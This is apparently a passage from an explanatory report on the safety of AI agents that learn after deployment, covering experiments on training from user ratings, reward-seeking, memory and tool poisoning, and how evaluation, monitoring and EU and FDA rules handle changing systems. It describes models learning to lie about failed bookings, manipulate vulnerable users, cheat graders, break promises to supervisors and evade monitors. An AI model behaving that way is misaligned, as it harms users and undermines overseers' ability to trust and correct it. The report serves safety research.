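| Will automated research supply the missing ability? | Laboratories work much faster, but agents' gains on unfamiliar jobs grow no faster than before | Those gains accelerate soon after AI takes over the research |

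Erdil's predictions for 2027 offer an early test. He expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games. A long game is closer to a job than the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are, because a player may need to remember in the thirtieth hour something that happened in the second. Beating the game wouldn't prove that the agent had learned it by playing, since many games have published guides that could be in its training data. Researchers would have to measure how much the earlier hours of play improved its performance.

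## How continued learning can change an agent's behaviour for the worse

A developer who trains a model before release can choose the tasks, leave out harmful text and correct side effects, but an agent that keeps learning in service learns from whatever it encounters in its work. It may earn reward for bad behaviour, pick up habits that nobody rewarded, revise its own aims or absorb false records. In experiments, bad rewards have changed models' behaviour, and models have picked up unrewarded habits. A bad reward has also made at least one widely used product worse. In tests, agents have readily accepted corrupted material. The concern that an agent might revise its own aims for the worse still rests mostly on argument.

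### Training on users' approval

Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer they like even if it isn't good. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, these simulated users talked to the model and rated it up or down, and training made the well-rated behaviour more likely.

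In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to steal or abuse drugs. The model behaved well in most of the settings at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

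Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with vulnerable users as a small minority. Even when these users made up only 2%, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, and it behaved properly with everyone else. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else. A model that gave it to everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, and would learn to avoid it. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn +1 from each vulnerable user and avoid the −1 from everyone else. A supervisor who read 100 conversations at random would see only about two with vulnerable users.

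The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety training into the rounds did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but the model being trained sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration.

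This is an old experiment on a small model, and the researchers wrote gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, which made them easier to identify than real people might be. It shows that the incentive exists and that training can lead a model to act on it, but not how often this would happen with real users.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a real product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company's tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had thought the model's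 manner slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Working for the grader

Reward hacking, which Cursor saw in its coding agent, exploits a flaw in a particular reward. RL may also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader (the person or program that scores its work) rewards, and doing that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and points out that it can produce good behaviour. For example, a model might consider making a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers, but decide against it because a grader would probably notice. The same model might cheat in a job where nobody checks.

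A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what models have learned about the grader. The researchers used checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from an RL run that developed the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model without any safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

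| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke the promise when documents had the grader rewarding honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoints also sided with the grader over users and developers more than the early ones did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. RL therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

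The o3 checkpoints were never a finished product, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL run was probably much smaller than o3's, so both results could be right.

Theory also gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking from an agent with a varied job. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that suits one kind of task earns reward in about 100 attempts, while a habit of guessing what the grader wants can earn it in all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a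 fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. In a simpler model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The framework has passed tests on several RL systems, but the link between variety and reward-seeking remains a hypothesis.

Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the detected cases but confined that learning to a designated set of weights, which they removed after training. Removing these weights could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor had not caught, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors. An agent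 that never stops training would need a different procedure, because it has no final stage at which to remove the weights.

### Habits that nobody rewarded

RL can make a habit more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it, as long as the habit occurs more often in high-reward answers than in others. Suppose a grader rewards only correctness, but a model flatters the user more often in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If one round of training makes every correct answer 1.5 times as likely and every wrong answer half as likely, the model will flatter users more often than before.

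| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 45% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 20% |

Flattery has risen from 40% of answers to 50%, although it earned nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

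Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which training changed each answer's probability. The covariance is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to show the trait. In the example it is 0.10, which matches the rise of ten percentage points. The formula is part of the Price equation from biology, which describes how a trait spreads under natural selection.

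To test the rule, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for answering correctly. The rule closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow suggestions changed during training. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the final test. This isn't a perfect example of an unrewarded habit, because following a suggestion that is right half the time directly raises the reward of a model that can't do the sum. A stronger model would gain less from this.

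A habit's initial frequency also affects how quickly it spreads. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 is reinforced as much as one that appears in 10% with an advantage of 0.1. As the rare behaviour becomes more common, it is reinforced more strongly, so an operator could see almost nothing wrong for many rounds and then watch a habit spread quickly. The report also found that a model's behaviour before RL helps predict its later behaviour, but that the frequencies can change dramatically in between.

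### Losing caution through practice

Training on harmless tasks can also weaken safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with Absolute-Zero, a system in which one model invents coding problems and then learns by solving them. The problems contained nothing openly harmful, but every version they tested gave more unsafe answers after this practice. When they checked two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually. Some of the models tested were base models, which had not had the safety training of a released assistant, so they may have had weaker safeguards to begin with.

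A second system, SEAgent, practised computer tasks, concentrating on the parts where it had failed. Before this practice, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites. Afterwards, it followed those instructions and clicked on the sites. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, except that the agent's task scores didn't measure the lost ability, and an operator who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

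Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training to repair one of the Absolute-Zero models. The training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

Bad practice material can cause more serious changes. In the best-known case, which researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. Højmark and colleagues cite similar results for models that learned to cheat on tests. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to associate cheating with acting against its users' wishes.

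New facts can also change an agent's behaviour, even without a reward. The invented documents in the o3 experiment only described a grader's criteria, yet they changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. If a deployed agent trains on the documents it reads, accurate ones, such as a manual explaining how its employer scores its work, could affect it in the same way. The agent could also learn dangerous material that the developer had removed from its original training text.

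### Bad lessons from memory and tools

An agent with fixed weights can also learn to behave badly. Shao and colleagues gave one coding agent three rounds of practice on ordinary software problems, and it saved the strategies that worked. With those strategies in context, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code.

Another test used 40 short histories written for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history contained past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. One medical agent's history showed that reassuring people had earned good ratings, so when a user reported a gunshot wound, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models made unsafe choices in these cases.

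A third agent improved its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. After 20 rounds of changes, it settled on writing three separate answers and choosing the best. This seemingly harmless change is risky because the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous. The original agent complied with 54.4% of such requests. If three attempts at a request were independent, at least one would comply 1 − 0.456³, or about 91%, of the time, and the agent would often choose that answer.

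| What the agent learned | Measure | Before | After | With a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding strategies in memory | Complied with harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Histories of past ratings | Made unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| An improved workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
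| An improved workflow | Complied with harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

For the memory tests, the warning was an instruction to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. For the workflow, it was a reminder to consider safety when choosing an answer. Each warning recovered only part of the loss. The memory instruction might also reduce the benefit of keeping notes by making an agent less likely to follow good ones.

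The researchers chose the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the 71.8% measures how models respond to a bad history, not how often one arises. A longer simulation suggests how one could arise. A customer-service agent worked through 100 rounds with simulated customers and behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings and started giving them too freely. This change followed a single incident, whereas safety in the Absolute-Zero models had declined gradually.

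Saved tools can be unsafe too. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to build a tool. In the second, careless use of that tool could cause damage. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In slightly more than half of those cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

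Some of this is ordinary bad programming, and an agent that wrote a new tool for every task would make some of the same mistakes. But when an agent saves a tool, one mistake can affect every later task that uses it. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for weaknesses and checking it again whenever the agent uses it in a new setting, but they did not test this.

### Agents that revise their own aims

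The safety researchers who see lifelong learning as a matter of degree also expect capable agents to reflect on their aims. An agent working on a long task has to revise its smaller goals, as when it drops a plan that isn't working. If it can save its conclusions, it may eventually revise its larger goals too, since its instructions might conflict or fail to cover a situation it meets. An agent told to serve "the customer", for instance, may have to decide what that means once most of its customers are other AI agents.

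These researchers expect such reflection to replace many separate values with a few simpler ones. Suppose an agent has rules against lying, revealing private records and pressuring customers. It might notice that breaking any of them leads to complaints, and conclude that its real aim is to avoid complaints. The new principle accounts for all three rules in the cases the agent has seen, but it permits a lie that nobody will discover.

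This can happen without bad intentions, and reflection could also improve an agent's values. People sometimes become fairer by asking what their moral rules have in common. But the argument goes further than the evidence, and its supporters list experiments on realistic goal changes as future work. Shao's refund agent shows that part of the process is possible, since it drew a false general rule from one success, but that rule was about how to get good ratings, not what the agent valued.

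If an agent reflected in readable notes, a supervisor could follow and correct the changes, but this is becoming harder to rely on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of research at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to directly inspect what happens inside a model.

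### When copies share what they learn

A bad lesson normally affects only the agent that learned it, but it can affect every copy of that agent if they share a memory store or a set of weights that keeps changing. A bad refund rule that loses a company a few payments when one customer-service agent follows it would lose far more if a thousand copies did.

The same safety researchers worry more specifically that some traits may spread better than others. Unlike other copies, one that tried to gain influence would have a reason to write notes that the others would retrieve and follow. Over many rounds of sharing, influence-seeking notes could fill more of the store. The researchers also describe how the risks could combine: an agent picks up a bad goal in one kind of task, reflection turns it into a lasting aim, and shared memory carries it to the other copies. No experiment described here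 has shown this whole sequence.

Keeping a separate memory for each customer would limit the spread, but operators have a reason to share memory between customers, because a shared model learned its users' preferences faster than separate models did in the tests of OpenClaw-RL described earlier. An operator could get some of that benefit by sharing only lessons that a person or an independent checker has approved, although checking them takes extra work.

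### Planted experience

An outsider who can add false material to an agent's experience can change its behaviour without altering its weights or instructions. The agent may treat a false record as something it learned itself. The damage can appear long after the outsider has gone, in a task with no obvious connection to the original contact. Since at least 2024, researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents' memories and on the document collections that agents search.

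Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would notice malicious code in software they were about to adopt as a tool. They hid such code in copies of eight popular public projects, making 371 samples. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of them, and two models refused just 0.27% each. When the researchers told the agent to assess the project's safety first, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69% and another's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%, but both still accepted nearly a third of the samples.

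Users can also corrupt an agent's training through their feedback. Williams and colleagues note that some people may deliberately reward harmful behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues saw the same risk in their own method. A large company that trains on millions of interactions can dilute a few malicious ones, but each message has more influence when an agent learns from each user separately. The 2% experiment suggests that dilution has limits, because a model can learn to behave badly with only the people who reward it for doing so.

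An agent can also record false experience without an attacker. The Claude model that kept falling through a trapdoor in Pokémon had written down the wrong location itself. The same precautions would help in both cases. A memory store can record where each entry came from, keep material from strangers apart from the agent's own observations, and require a second source before the agent acts on anything important. These precautions would be harder to apply to weights, where information from different sources ends up mixed together.

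### Whether good conduct lasts

Training can also improve behaviour in cases it doesn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on one test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

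OpenAI reported a similar effect from RL on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with a 20-billion-parameter open model. The model improved on subjects outside the training data and on general alignment tests, and became more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Their results on other models were much weaker. They suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

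Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training failed to carry over. Explaining principles and giving varied examples seems to work better than training a model directly on the test, but developers can't yet predict reliably which lessons will carry over to other contexts.

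A lifelong learner has to keep behaving well through further training as well as in new situations. An agent that resists a hostile prompt may still change after months of reward for the wrong behaviour. According to the rule that Soubki and colleagues derived, honesty becomes less common in any round of training that makes honest answers less likely on average. The booking assistant's users gave it poor ratings for admitting errors, so each round tended to reduce whatever honesty it had at the start. Better training before release might slow that decline, but a lasting remedy would also have to change which answers earn good ratings from users.

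## Testing and approving an agent that keeps changing

Developers test most models before release, but the changes described in the last section happen afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model ensures that customers use the same weights that passed the tests. As Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), current tests assume that a system will behave the same way next month and for every user, but neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps learning after release.

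A hypothetical customer-service agent passes 1,000 safety tests in January and starts work with an empty memory store. It handles 20 cases a day and saves one lesson from each as a note, so after six months, or about 125 working days, it has 2,500 notes. If it retrieves five notes for each new case, about 800 trillion different sets could end up in its context. Most would hardly affect its behaviour, but the January tests covered none of them. One note might be the false rule that refunds earn good ratings, which misled the agent in the simulation by Shao and colleagues.

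If the agent changes its weights instead, the operator can rerun the January tests on each new version. This becomes expensive when every customer has a separate copy. A company with 1,000 customers and weekly updates would have to test 26,000 versions in six months, which would cost $2.6 million at $100 per round of tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing after every update would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user.

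### What the first tests can't cover

An agent may gain a dangerous ability after release without anyone intending it. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes a model that passes an audit of whether it can help with biological weapons, then slowly becomes more capable while working in a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use the amount of training computation to decide which models need closer regulation, but that figure is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning in use.

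Continued learning also weakens the protection developers get by filtering dangerous material out of training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay by AI safety researchers, argues that current models can absorb only a limited amount of such material through their context, while a strong lifelong learner could study all of it after release. An operator could filter what the agent learns from, but a malicious user could supply the material piece by piece, which is harder to detect than a complete dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

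Long histories are hard to reproduce in a test. Evaluators can generate a memory store as large as the one an agent will have after six months, but the entries also need to fit together. In real work, a complaint in March might lead to an exception in April and a mistaken general rule in June. According to the essay, evaluators probably can't build such chains of events in practice before release.

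Short tests can miss problems even when the agent's weights don't change. *OpenART* (2026) provides more than 10,000 test scenarios in 50 fields. It keeps the agent's task and safety rules fixed while changing the environment the agent sees. The experiments showed that unsafe effects can stay hidden over long interactions. They also showed differences in safety that couldn't be attributed to the underlying model, so an operator has to test the complete agent, not just the model.

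### Which updates a supervisor can check

The essay distinguishes updates by how easily people can read them, how far they can move the agent from the version that passed its tests, and how many copies of the agent they affect.

| Property | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Readable: a supervisor can read a note or script and delete it | Opaque: a supervisor has to infer the effect of new weights from behaviour |
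| Extent | Bounded: the agent must stay close to the tested version | Unbounded: the agent can drift as far as its experience takes it |
| Reach | Individual: a bad lesson affects one copy | Shared: a bad lesson affects every copy |

According to the essay, unbounded, opaque updates are much more dangerous than bounded, readable ones, especially when many copies share them. But a bound is useful only if it limits the changes that matter. If an operator capped a notes file at 200 lines, the single line "approve every refund" would still transform the agent's behaviour. A limit on the average change in a model's answers could still allow a complete change in how it treats the 2% of users who are vulnerable.

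Reading also takes time. At 30 seconds per note, a supervisor would need about 21 hours to read all 2,500. Software could pick out the edits that most need attention. Leshin, Shah and Timmis, in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, use an embedding model to score each edit to an agent's skill file:

score = v · [E(new text) − E(old text)]

E is the embedding, and v is a direction that the method learns from edits that did or didn't strengthen a trait. A high score means the edit resembles those that strengthened the trait. The researchers tested the method on 68 pairs of skill files and only one trait, a tendency to seek data. They warn that an attacker could write edits that avoid detection, and they have not yet worked out how to combine the scores of many small edits into an estimate of the whole agent's risk.

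Readable memory has safety benefits too. It lets a supervisor inspect what the agent has retained as well as what it is doing now. A good record of past work could also help an honest agent explain an odd decision more accurately months later.

Continued learning could also help developers correct faults sooner. When an agent handles a new situation badly, the developer could train it on that situation at once, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. The essay suggests that a model updated daily could also get a little training in good conduct before each release. However, a method that teaches skills well may not teach good conduct equally well, and added safety training helped little in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

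### Approving an update

An operator can treat each update as a new release. The procedure below combines checks from the systems described earlier with safeguards that Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend.

1. The system logs the proposed change, the experience behind it and the version it would replace. For a note, the log shows the exact edit. For weights, it can show the training data and settings but not what the agent learned from them.
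2. A separate copy of the agent tries out the change, first on past cases without the power to act and then with a few customers. A short trial misses slow effects, such as the change in the refund agent, which came only after dozens of safe rounds.
3. The operator runs regression tests, which should cover refusals as well as abilities. They miss any failure that nobody thought to test for.
4. If the results are good, the operator releases the update to more customers in stages. Each customer's agent may have different notes, so a change that was safe in the trial can still combine badly with another agent's memory.
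5. Monitors watch the agent at work. Developers usually calibrate them on the version they first released. As the agent learns, the monitors may raise false alarms about things it now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure.
6. If something goes wrong, the operator restores an earlier version. This can't undo refunds the agent has already paid or remove lessons that other agents have copied. If the fault entered in week 3 and came to light in week 20, a full rollback also discards 17 weeks of useful learning, unless the operator can replay the log without the bad lesson.

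Frequent updates require more reliable regression tests. If 5% of updates are harmful and the tests catch 90% of those, 0.5% of all updates are harmful and still pass. With one update a day, the chance that at least one harmful update passes in 180 days is 1 − 0.995¹⁸⁰, or about 59%.

Small losses can also add up. An operator might accept any update that lowers a safety score by no more than half a point, since a difference that small could be chance. Sixty such updates could lower the score by 30 points, even though each one passed. So the operator needs to compare every new version with the original release as well as the previous version.

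Tests lose their value if the agent learns from them. Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, warn that when developers use test results to make targeted changes to an agent, the tests begin to measure memorisation. An operator therefore needs to keep some tests out of the update process and replace any that influence an update. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises operators to turn past runs into reusable lessons and then check that the agent does better on similar tasks. That check isn't enough by itself, because the refund agent could pass it if the score came from customers' ratings.

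### Testing where the agent is heading

Nobody can test every version fully, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying an agent's trajectory, or how its behaviour develops over time. They describe a learning system by its internal state, which includes its context, notes and weights. Any exchange can alter that state.

The state is far too large to judge directly. Evaluators would instead estimate a behavioural profile, which covers what the system can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. They would try to find out which profiles the system could reach, and to predict where a particular deployed copy was heading. For the customer-service agent, the process might work as follows:

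1. Before release, evaluators give many copies of the agent different long histories. They write some in advance and use simulated customers, who react to the agent's decisions, to produce others. In some, the agent chooses what to do next.
2. Each copy learns from feedback in the same way as it would in service.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test each copy's abilities and conduct.
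4. They use the results to train a monitor that takes an agent's current state and its likely next inputs and predicts its later test results. It might estimate a 15% chance that an agent will be giving unjustified refunds within a month.
5. In service, the operator pauses learning or restores an earlier version if the monitor predicts trouble or can no longer predict reliably.

Forecasts may fail if small differences between agents grow quickly, as they do in weather systems. If two agents differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour and the gap doubles every week, it will be about 1 after ten weeks. Measuring the agents' starting states ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only a little over three weeks.

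The simulated histories may also miss a pattern of behaviour that an agent settles into and rarely leaves. A few early rewards for generosity might make one agent lenient, and its leniency could attract customers who reward further leniency. If 1% of histories led to this pattern, 100 simulated histories would have a 37% chance of including none of them. Simulation can therefore show that the danger exists, but it cannot rule the danger out, however many histories turn out well. An attacker could also search for one of the rare histories that lead to the pattern.

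Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are in practice, and recommend starting with today's agents to find out. They also suggest designs that would make agents easier to predict. For example, an update rule could make copies with slightly different histories become more alike, or the system could stop learning before its behaviour moved beyond the range of reliable forecasts. They argue that output filters are not enough, because filters may miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. The proposal is reasonable but mostly a plan for research. Their example of a working forecast comes from *Belief Dynamics*, which predicts a model's behaviour as evidence accumulates in its context, a much easier problem than forecasting an agent's behaviour over months of work.

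### What EU law lets a learning system change

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that answers questions about product reviews would normally fall outside both groups.

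*Article 43* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For most Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, the provider (normally the company that supplies the system) does this assessment itself, without an outside body. If a system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, adds that the first assessment must also have covered the change.

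CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report from a project supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, illustrates the rule with a system that ranks job applicants. If an employer retrains the system each year on the latest applications, its accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. A provider that had planned for this, set limits and assessed the risks could probably rely on the exception. If the employer also began using the system to assess staff for promotion, adding attendance records and video analysis that the provider had never assessed, the system would probably need a new assessment.

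The exception suits predictable learning better than open-ended learning. A provider can specify in advance how the system will retrain, which data it will use and how far its accuracy may change, but it can't list every lesson an agent will draw from six months of customer complaints. CERRE notes that providers have some choice in how broadly they define the first assessment, but changes still have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A plan that let an agent learn whatever seemed useful would be hard to reconcile with those limits.

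*Article 15* requires providers to eliminate feedback loops in systems that continue to learn, or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might favour graduates of one university and then train on the records of the people it helped to hire. Where appropriate, the article also calls for measures against data poisoning, which would cover some attacks that plant false experience.

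These requirements don't all apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and left the exception for learning systems unchanged. Article 43 was not postponed, so it still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it should have little practical effect until the later dates, because the postponed sections define high-risk systems and set the requirements that an assessment checks.

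High-risk systems put on the market before those dates must meet the Act's requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Providers of older learning systems will need to work out whether accumulated learning can count as a change in design. Machinery, which includes many industrial robots, will get its own AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

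This scheme is harder to apply to general-purpose models because they have no initial assessment for a single intended purpose to use as a baseline. The EU's Joint Research Centre has examined how to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. Regulators could compare the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified versions, or use indirect measures based on how the developer changed the model.

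### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

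For example, a plan for software that detects an eye disease might allow retraining every three months on images from the same type of camera, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of cases in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could release a version that found 92% without going back to the FDA, but would need to go back before the software could diagnose a second disease, which the plan doesn't cover. The approach resembles the exception in Article 43, but a manufacturer needs FDA authorisation for its plan, while most providers of Annex III systems assess their own.

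An update can follow its plan and still cause problems in other systems that rely on the updated one. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and its accuracy improves. But a given score now means something slightly different, and the alarm system's provider never tested it with the new scores. If the share of patients in the high-risk group fell from 20% to 12%, for instance, 8% of patients would lose the more sensitive alarms even though the alarm system itself had not changed.

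Responsibility is also harder to assign when a product learns from its users. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent using an AI tool that a software company has adapted for insurers. Through ordinary use, the insurance agent gradually teaches the tool to discriminate illegally against clients, without meaning to and perhaps without being able to detect it. The tool's original developer knows more about such risks but no longer controls what it learns. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. This rule works well enough when a company deliberately adds a feature, but it is unclear who has modified a system that changed through everyday use.

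### How developers release learning systems

Large developers have mostly avoided this problem by keeping the weights fixed between releases. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that outsiders know little about how often developers update their models.

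In their essay, the safety researchers consider it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates. They suggest that companies may instead keep such agents for their own research, give access to a few trusted partners, and regularly release fixed copies that have passed tests. Competition could change this, particularly if openly available agents with unbounded updates turned out to be much more capable.

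Under that arrangement, the agents that change most would work inside the companies that build them, and tests of the public copies wouldn't show how the internal ones had changed. A developer would need to retest the internal agents after a set amount of learning, whether or not it planned to release them.
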